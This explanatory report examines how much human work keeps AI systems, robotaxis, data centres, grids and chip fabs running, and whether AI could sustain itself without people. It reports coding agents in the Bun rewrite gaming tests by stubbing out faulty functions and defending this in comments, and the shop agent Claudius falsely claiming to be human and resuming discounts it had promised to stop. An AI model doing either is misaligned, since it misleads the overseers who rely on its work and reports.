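
An error ends a run only if the agent fails to repair it. Suppose that a task has n steps, the agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and it repairs a share r of its errors. If the steps are independent,

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

| Errors per 100 steps | Share repaired | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.004% |
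| 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% |

The agent in the third row makes five times as many errors as the one in the second but is much more likely to finish. Raising the share of errors repaired from 90% to 99% helps as much as making a tenth as many errors, and is probably easier, since people also make mistakes all the time and finish long jobs by noticing them. In its original paper, METR attributes much of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

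An agent can fix only the mistakes it notices. A program prints an error message when it crashes, but a shopkeeper who sets a price too low gets no such warning, because the customer is happy to pay it.

### Shops run by agents

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, built the simulation Vending-Bench to test whether agents can run a simple business for months. In the original version, published in 2025, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, and sets the prices in a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

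Some runs failed completely, which the average doesn't show. In one, the agent misread a date and believed that an order had arrived before it had. It couldn't stock the machine, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A person watching would have seen at once that the agent only needed to wait for the delivery, but the test didn't allow anyone to step in, and the business failed.

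Newer models do much better. In a later version that lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro turned the $500 into about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in February 2026. Both results were still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

Running a shop for real customers is harder. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. During the first phase, which The Decoder describes as a month-long experiment, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

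Claudius lost much of the money by being too agreeable. Anthropic later recalled that employees had talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. When one employee questioned the discounts, Claudius said it would stop them, but it was offering them again within days. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. That episode ended without anyone stepping in, when Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day and decided it had all been a joke. Anthropic couldn't explain how the episode started or why it ended that way.

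For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI boss called Seymour Cash. The shop became profitable and rarely had a losing week, according to The Decoder. *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) points out that the changes were made together, so nobody can say which of them helped. People still had to stop some bad decisions. Both agents favored a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

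A second copy of the shop, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, lost hundreds of dollars. Journalists persuaded the AI running it to give away its stock, and it also bought them a PlayStation 5. They were trying to make it fail, as some of Anthropic's staff had been, so an ordinary shop would lose less. But some of an ordinary shop's customers would also try to get goods for free, and they would come back once they knew which tactics worked.

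In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and Luna hired people to staff it. This is close to the arrangement Cotra describes, in which people do the physical work that an AI decides on.

### A large software job with one supervisor

Software suits agents much better than shopkeeping because tests can expose errors within minutes. In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had over half a million lines of code. Jarred Sumner, who supervised the agents, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. The agents took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

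Sumner's account is not independent, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He also used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But people do use the result. The programmer Simon Willison found signs of the new version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Willison, 2026).

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. Sumner still had to step in repeatedly.

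| What went wrong | What Sumner did |
|---|---|
| Within two minutes, agents were undoing one another's work in the shared files | Banned the commands responsible |
| The work then went too slowly | Divided the agents among four copies of the code |
| Agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify it | Told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it |
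| Heavy tests used up the machine's resources | Put limits on each test, though the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times |

He usually changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code himself, so one change could fix thousands of files. This let one person supervise 64 agents, but he spent most of the 11 days reading their output and looking for problems.

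Bun's existing tests made this possible. They make more than a million checks, and because they are written in a third language, they worked on the new version unchanged. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed the tests on every platform, and he made sure the agents hadn't skipped any. The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one lacked. In one case, an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value where the original used 2,048, which caused crashes in large projects. The tests missed this fault, and the team fixed it later.

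The job also doesn't show that Claude has a time horizon of three working years. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the translation could be split by file in the same way, but some of it couldn't, such as untangling circular dependencies between parts of the program.

### Robotaxis and their remote helpers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried paying passengers for years in cars with nobody at the wheel. The cars can't wait for a test suite to reveal a mistake, so they request help from a person when they are uncertain. Waymo's experience is the best available evidence on how much help a physical AI system needs in daily use.

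Waymo described the work of its remote assistants in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. An assistant may check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion, and it keeps control of the steering and brakes. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

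Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their self-driving cars request remote help, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies, so even the number of requests wouldn't show how much help it needed.

Waymo's published figures do set an upper limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars making over 400,000 trips a week. Seventy people around the clock come to 11,760 hours a week, so

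11,760 × 60 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes

is the most remote attention that an average trip can receive, even if the assistants are never idle. The true figure is probably well below that. A taxi driver gives the trip his full attention from start to finish, so Waymo has removed nearly all of the human work of driving.

The figure leaves out people who help the cars on the street. A Waymo car can't leave with a door open, and passengers sometimes forget to close one. Tow-truck drivers can earn more than $20 for closing it, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. They also collect cars with dead batteries.

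Human help can also make things worse. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The car was able to reject bad advice, but that didn't prevent the violation.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road for responses and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

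Enough staff for a normal day can be far too few in such an hour. Waymo hasn't published the rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 70 assistants serve 800 cars, and each request takes an assistant one minute. If each car requests help once an hour, about 13 assistants are busy at a time. Now suppose each car requests help at a junction after every four minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only 70 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 800/70, or about 11.4, minutes. It drives for four of those minutes and blocks the road for the other seven.

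*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that someone had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo operated only a little more than 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs).

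Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service sooner. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies. But more staff might not have been enough. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam can mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car's request separately.

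Waymo's main technical remedy was to reduce how often its cars request human help. It began sending them information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should help in another blackout, but not in other kinds of emergency. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026, some with flat batteries, and that road crews and tow trucks had to clear them away.

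California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to overtake a police patrol that was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand, as police did at some San Francisco junctions during the blackout. In the same week, several cars failed to get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

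## What human work keeps the computers running?

Large AI models run in data centres that hold thousands of servers in tall racks. A typical server has eight GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic, along with fast memory, ordinary processors, disks and network cards. Switches and cables connect the servers, and fans or pumps carry away the heat. All of these parts sometimes fail, though few people see it happen. Software can work around many of the failures, but it can't replace a broken part.

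### What broke in 54 days

Meta published an unusually detailed count of such failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training of its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 GPUs, stopped 466 times during one 54-day period. Planned work, such as software upgrades, caused 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, almost eight a day.

| Cause | Unexpected stops |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
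| The GPU's main memory | 72 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
| Everything else, including power supplies and disks | 30 |

Meta's table gives 30.1% for the 148 stops caused by faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the error, because the counts add up to exactly 419. Going by the counts, faults in GPUs and their main memory caused 220 of the 419 stops, just over half.

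The job needed significant manual work to resume only three times in the 54 days. The software regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. When a server fails, the software finds it, removes it from the job, brings in a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint. The software doesn't repair the failed server, and the count of three doesn't include the work of the technicians who later pulled it out of its rack.

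Spare servers run out quickly if nobody repairs the broken ones. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a smaller model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve, and reports hardware trouble almost every week. If one server a week had broken for good, the reserve would have lasted a month. Repairs often depend on outside companies. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips, reports that repair times depended mainly on the schedules of the firms that serviced the chips.

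*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, hardware again caused 78% of interruptions. Memory was the most common cause, with 155 interruptions, while cooling caused only two. Faulty GPU computation had dropped from the most common cause to the fourth, partly because Meta now isolates faulty chips more aggressively.

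The faults that still took a lot of human time were the silent ones, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind and related numerical errors to seven servers. The investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion weights suddenly jumped to enormous values.

At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. If every chip has to stop and restart together, recovery takes ten of those minutes, which leaves eight, or 44% of the time, for training. Their new method lets the other groups of servers keep training while the affected group restarts, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%. This saves a lot of machine time, but a technician still has to visit the same number of broken servers.

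Many faults need more than a software restart but don't require replacing a chip. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. One common GPU error there required staff to reboot the whole server, which took 23 hours in one incident. Another error continued for 17 days because no monitoring had alerted anyone to reset the chip. A reset requires no spare parts, and nobody has to be on site if the command can be sent over the network, so software could take over more of this work.

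### How fast would a fleet of chips shrink?

Meta's count gives a yearly rate if every stop blamed on a GPU or its main memory is treated as a dead chip:

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

or about 9% a year. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, made this calculation, and SpaceDaily later carried a report that called the result an annual failure rate. But Meta had counted interruptions. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that most GPU memory errors need only a restart, after which the chip uses a spare row of memory in place of the bad one.

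He prefers to count replacements. Staff at Delta replaced six cards, which works out at 0.36% a year for Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, and 0.82% for the newer H100. These rates are much better evidence about dead chips, but they are based on very few. The H100 rate comes from two replacements, so by the usual statistics the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than Meta's. Its A100s were busy about half the time when Cui and colleagues measured them, and its H100s about a fifth of the time.

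If a fleet loses a share f of its remaining chips each year and nobody replaces any, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × (1 − f)^t

The last column of the table shows a harsher case, in which one failed chip disables an eight-chip server. The share of servers still working is then (1 − f)^(8t).

| Yearly loss | Basis | Chips left of 100,000 after five years | Eight-chip servers with no dead chip |
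|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | A100s replaced at Delta | 98,200 | 87% |
| 0.82% | H100s replaced at Delta | 96,000 | 72% |
| 3% | High end for Delta's H100s | 85,900 | 30% |
| 9% | Every GPU or memory stop at Meta treated as a dead chip | 62,400 | 2% |

These estimates assume a constant failure rate, independent failures, and uninterrupted power and cooling. The true figure for an unattended fleet probably lies between the last two columns, since software can often use the seven good chips in a server, but a dead power supply or network card can cut off all eight. Failures of whole servers are also more common than chip replacements. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failures of 2–5% a month, many of which needed repair by the manufacturer. If those are percentages of servers, and no failed server returned to service, between 5% and 30% would still be working after five years.

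### Do chips last three years or nine?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. How many chips in a fleet still work after five years depends on how their failures are spread over time. If chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, 43% still work after five years. If they all wear out between five and seven years, the whole fleet still works after five years and none of it does after seven.

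Some people think even five years is too long. In 2024 an investor posted a quotation, supposedly from an architect at Google's parent company, that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Shilov reported the claim but couldn't verify who had made it. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, thinks the quotation came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, which would give them a reason to sound confident.

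There is better evidence that AI chips last for many years, although much of it comes from companies with an interest in saying so. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google's head of AI infrastructure has said that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are fully in use. ServerNews' *AWS* suggests that both men may have been trying to calm investors. In *Nvidia* (2026), the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims that the chips it sells last eight years or more. A signed contract is harder to dismiss than these statements. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s into 2029, nine years after their launch.

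Much of the dispute over chip lifespans is about money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that newer chips do so much more work per watt that an old chip may stop earning enough to pay for its electricity. That is a serious problem for a company that has promised its shareholders six years of income. It would hardly matter in a world without people, because no newer chips would be competing for the same power.

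Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from 2012 with 18,688 GPUs. According to the laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, the GPUs began failing in 2016 because a resistor on the circuit boards was corroding, and failures were more common where the chips were hotter or busier. Min (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, mentions records for more than 30,000 GPUs, so the laboratory must have installed over 11,000 replacements. Anyone who had predicted later failures from Titan's failure rate in its first three years would have badly underestimated them.

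Goedecke uses Titan as evidence that GPUs have long lives, because more than 95% of those in its best-cooled section survived three years. He chose that section to exclude the effects of poor cooling, which is reasonable for estimating how long a chip can last, but an abandoned data centre would not stay well cooled for long.

Five to seven years is probably too pessimistic for a well-cooled chip. For the newest chips, which run hotter, nobody can yet know.

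### What would stop first?

If the staff of one data centre walked out and everyone else kept working, the computers might run for weeks or months while servers failed one by one. A problem affecting the whole building would probably end the run. The Delta supercomputer had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, none of them caused by a GPU. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado one.

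If everyone in the world stopped work, electricity would very likely fail long before the chips. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, because it stores very little energy. When a power station suddenly drops out, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Engineers estimate the initial rate as

df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, S is the capacity of the generators still running, and H measures how many seconds their spinning parts could supply full output from stored energy alone. On a 50-hertz grid with H at 4 seconds, losing 5% of supply makes the frequency fall by about 0.3 hertz a second. Automatic switches in continental Europe start cutting off customers at 49 hertz, so without any response they would act after roughly three seconds.

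When a fault hits the power grid, power stations and batteries automatically adjust their output within seconds, because people are far too slow to do it. Over the following minutes, hours and days, human controllers replace the reserves that the fault used up, decide which plants will run the next day, and send crews to fallen lines. Without them the grid could survive a first fault, and perhaps several more, but each one would leave it weaker.

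Texas came close to a total blackout in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power stations and gas supplies. The grid normally runs at 60 hertz, but its frequency stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, generators would have started disconnecting to avoid damage. Controllers stopped the fall by ordering local power companies to cut off customers. A program could have given that order, but crews had to thaw frozen equipment before supply could recover.

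A dead grid is also hard to restart, because most power stations need electricity to start up. Staff begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric dams, and reconnect the rest piece by piece while keeping supply and demand in balance. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, restoring it took until the early hours of the next day, with full staffing and help from neighbouring countries.

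If people stopped working, how long the electricity lasted would depend heavily on the fuel. Gas-fired stations store little gas on site and rely on pipelines, whose compressors and controls need upkeep. Coal stations may have weeks of coal in the yard, but people have to keep it moving into the plant and clear away the ash. A nuclear reactor holds fuel for a year or two, but its safety systems will shut it down after many kinds of fault, including a grid failure, and people have to restart it. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, and a data centre with its own dam would probably run longer than any other.

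Operators size a data centre's backup power for an interruption and expect help to arrive. Batteries cover the minutes until diesel generators start, and the diesel typically lasts a day or two.

Losing the cooling would be quicker still. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's current racks at 120 to 140 kilowatts and notes that they need liquid cooling. Suppose that such a rack weighs 1.4 tonnes, that its materials take 500 joules to warm a kilogram by one degree, and that the heat spreads evenly. If the liquid stops flowing at 120 kilowatts, the temperature rises by

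120,000 / (1,400 × 500) ≈ 0.17 °C per second

or about 10 °C a minute. The chips themselves would heat up much faster and shut down to avoid damage. Spare pumps and chillers make such a failure rare, but they can fail together. In July 2022, during a record heatwave, several redundant cooling systems failed at a Google data centre in London, and Google had to turn off part of it.

| What stops | How long the computers would probably keep running |
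|---|---|
| Flow of cooling liquid | Seconds to minutes |
| Grid power, with only batteries as backup | Minutes |
| Grid power, with diesel generators | A day or two |
| Upkeep of power stations and gas supply | Hours to weeks, longer for some dams |
| Repairs to servers | Months to years |
| Supply of new chips | Years |

Nobody has tested any of this on a real grid, and the ranges are rough. But the order is fairly secure.

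### Where a replacement chip comes from

Even if power and cooling stayed on and a robot could install a new card in a server, the robot would still need the card. Making one takes many months and involves work on several continents.

In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the processor and its memory, which are separate pieces of silicon, side by side on another thin piece of silicon that carries thousands of connections between them. This sits on a board whose insulating film comes mostly from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all the memory.

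The processor itself comes from a chip factory, or fab, usually one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A fab builds up the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers, in a process of around a thousand steps that takes about three months. Each step adds, removes or alters a layer, and a particle far too small to see can ruin a chip. A simple model of the share of good chips is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 45% of the chips have no defects. If D doubles, only 20% do. Manufacturers rescue many of the rest by turning off the faulty parts, but a small loss of cleanliness or precision is still very expensive.

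Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that the fab needs to print the finest patterns. Each machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, which makes them give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct the light onto the wafer. ASML's engineers help keep the machine running at the fab. Its more than 100,000 parts come from suppliers around the world, so robots building a replacement without people would have to do the suppliers' work too.

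The materials for making chips have their own supply chains. Fabs need light-sensitive chemicals, mostly from Japan, and extremely pure gases. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made from very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, mining stopped for about two weeks. Chip production continued because companies had quartz in stock and people repaired the roads, the railway and the power lines.

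### How automated is a leading fab?

People rarely handle the wafers, and few are present on the production floor. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes, software selects the next machine, and the machines load and process them automatically.

TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. Many of them design processes, track down the causes of defects, or repair and adjust the machines. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says he doesn't know the industry well, but he suspects that most routine work in fabs is already automated and that people stay because machines sometimes need fixing. This seems right, and it means that counting automated steps would make a fab look far more independent of people than it is. Cotra wants a map of the production chain that would include a measure of how physically automated TSMC is.

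The people who fix the machines have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down. An engineer may know that one machine needs a slightly different setting after cleaning, without knowing why. Intel dealt with this through a policy called Copy Exactly. When it opened a new chip factory, it copied the old one down to details such as the length of pipes, because nobody could be sure which details mattered.

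Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He thinks restarting the fabs could well take decades. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI systems to do what Taiwanese chip engineers do, so AI might already have the knowledge by the time it mattered. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could also work it out for itself by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

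TSMC's factory in Arizona gives both Lee and Cotra some support. The company had the money, plans and machines, but in 2023 it delayed production by a year because it couldn't find enough local workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production began late in 2024, and a TSMC executive soon reported that the share of good chips was slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. So tacit knowledge can move in a few years when people who have it can teach others. In Lee's case, none of those people are left, and Cotra's first reply requires AI systems to learn from them while they are still there.

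The second reply is that AI could work everything out by trial and error, which would take time. If chips last as long as the Delta figures suggest, existing chips could keep running for years while AI systems relearned how to make more, but only if the power problem had already been solved some other way.

### Closure

Closure is an engineering term for the share of the parts, energy and information a production system needs that it makes for itself. NASA took up the idea in a 1980 summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, on whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself.

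The study's design starts with a "seed" of about 100 tonnes of machinery from Earth. Robots dig up lunar soil, a processing plant extracts metals and other materials, and a factory turns these into parts for a second factory. Sunlight supplies the power. The team aimed to make one copy in a year. They divided closure into three kinds. Closure of matter requires the soil and the machines to supply every material and part. Closure of energy requires enough power for all the work, including building the next power plant. Closure of information requires the system to have every instruction for making, assembling, running and repairing its parts.

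The team thought closure of 90 to 96% by mass might be practical. The rest would come from Earth, including items that are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. This would greatly reduce the mass a space agency has to launch. If a 100-tonne factory makes 96% of its own mass, each copy needs only 4 tonnes from Earth.

But the imports grow with the number of factories. If every factory makes one copy a year, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years, and the 1,023 copies need 4,092 tonnes of supplies from Earth, half of it in the final year. If the rockets stop, the factories can still make plenty of metal frames and solar panels, but they can't make controllers, so they can't finish another copy. Making 96% of the mass may also be much less than 96% of the difficulty, because the missing 4% includes the microchips, which need the whole supply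 chain from the quartz mine to the packaging plant.

### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose that keeping AI systems going takes 1,000 different tasks, all of them indispensable, and that machines learn to do 990. If x₁ is the rate at which the first task gets done, as a share of what is needed, and so on up to x₁₀₀₀, then the output of the whole system is

output = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀₀

With people present, all of these can be 1. If the people leave, ten of them drop to 0, and the output also drops to 0 once stocks run out. This is true even if the ten tasks are easy. If nine of them involve supplies that will last a year and the tenth is clearing a filter that blocks in a week, the system stops after a week.

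A company that automated 990 of 1,000 tasks would cut its wage bill by 99% if the tasks took equal amounts of labour, and it would have little reason to spend heavily on automating the last ten. Ordinary economic figures could therefore show nearly complete automation while the system still could not run without people.

The weak point of this argument is the word "indispensable", because people often find a way around a missing input. Before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers used. Chipmakers coped by recycling the gas and finding other sources. AI systems might similarly drop some of the ten tasks, for example by using older, simpler chips or running far fewer chips. But finding substitutes is also work, which people did in the case of neon.

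Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs, while companies keep paying people to do the rest. He points out that the remaining work will be spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

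## Can robots take over the physical work?

The mine in Chile would need no people if robots could do the last 1% of the work. Much of that 1% is manual work that robots have long been bad at, such as freeing a jammed belt or reconnecting a loose cable. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

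When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a member of IBM's team moved its pieces. A person also placed AlphaGo's stones in 2016. Some machines could move their own pieces. A home chess computer sold in 1982 had a small arm, but the arm worked only with the computer's own board and pieces. Handling any chess set on any table is much harder, especially with people nearby. At a Moscow tournament in 2022, a chess robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger when he reached for the board too soon.

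Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops control software for robots, gives the usual explanation of why physical tasks are hard for robots in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Our ancestors handled objects every day and almost never did calculus, so evolution made us very good at handling objects. We hardly notice the effort, and we can't describe how we do it well enough to program a machine. People also don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, so language models can't learn it from the web. The evolutionary claim is plausible but hard to test. The claim about missing data is easier to check, because if it is right, robots should improve quickly once somebody records enough movement.

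### From camera to motor

Many of the leading systems are vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Physical Intelligence built to control a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers. It receives images from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, along with the current joint positions and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".

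A language model that can process images first writes the next small step as text, for example "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller network then produces a short burst of movement, with a target position for every joint and gripper 50 times a second. The motors follow these targets, new images come in, and the cycle repeats. Making an espresso in 200 seconds takes 10,000 sets of targets.

The smaller network can't just learn the average of what people did. If half of them reached to the left of a jug and half to the right, the average movement would hit the jug. Developers instead train the network to remove noise. They take a recorded movement a and some random numbers ω, and mix them:

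x = ηa + (1 − η)ω

where η lies between 0 and 1. The network receives x, η and the pictures, and learns to predict ω − a. Suppose that the recorded angle of one joint is 30°, the random one is 70°, and η is 0.25. The mixture is 60° and the right prediction is 40°. Subtracting three-quarters of that from 60° gives back the original 30°. When the robot is working, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps. Depending on the noise, it may end up with the left-hand route or the right-hand one.

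### Imitation, then practice

The recordings come largely from people operating robots by remote control. Amin and colleagues used tens of thousands of hours of them, from many kinds of robot. The roboticist Benjie Holson writes in IEEE Spectrum that the operators can't properly feel the forces at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them.

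Imitation has another weakness. A small mistake can leave the robot in a position that the recordings don't cover, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Amin and colleagues therefore let the robot practise. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a separate network learned to estimate R, the number of steps left until success. The credit for a stretch of movement is

A = R(before) − R(after) − steps taken

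If the network predicts 3,000 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts 2,800, the remaining steps have fallen by 200 in only 50 steps. A is therefore 150, which means the movement saved three seconds. If the robot drops the cup and R rises to 3,500, A is −550. Each movement in the training data is labeled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on A. The model learns from movements with either label, and it is given the positive label when it runs the robot. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the correction always gets the positive label.

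Practice on real robots is slow. Each round of practice at folding T-shirts and shorts consisted of 300 attempts on four robots, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games. People had to judge each attempt and put everything back for the next one. Amin and colleagues thank the technicians who maintained and repaired the robots.

### What the best robots can do

After practice, the model succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every task except folding varied laundry, which the team measured on button-up shirts. On that task and on making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The team also had the model make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

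In September 2025 Holson published a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 household tasks, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. A Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, but its average success rate was 52%. Most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings. A version without the earlier training on robot data succeeded at none of them, which supports the view that missing data is a large part of Moravec's paradox.

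Ultra has used Physical Intelligence's models to pack online orders in warehouses, and Weave has used them to fold laundry, both as paid work. In both cases, remote staff stepped in when the robot got stuck, according to the companies' accounts published by Physical Intelligence (2026). Including Weave's own recordings in the early training halved the number of interventions per load. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports a packing speed of 165 items an hour and is the source of the table's 92% figure for laundry.

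Generalist AI, another American company, has reported the highest success rates. Its GEN-1 model folded 86 T-shirts in a row, folded over 200 boxes, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times, all without intervention, according to The Robot Report. The company says the model works almost three times as fast as earlier leading models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

| Model and date of result | Work | Result | Who reported it |
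|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics, March 2025 | Six long tasks, such as packing a lunch box | 79% success | Google DeepMind, its developer |
| π\*0.6, November 2025 | Espresso, boxes, simple laundry | Over 90% success | Physical Intelligence, its developer |
| π0.6, December 2025 | Household "Olympics" | 52% success | Physical Intelligence, its developer |
| π0.6, February 2026 | Packing orders for a full shift | 96.4% autonomy | Ultra, a partner company |
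| π0.6, February 2026 | Laundry at a customer's premises | 92% of the time without help | Weave, a partner company |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Six repetitive tasks | 99% success | Generalist AI, its developer |

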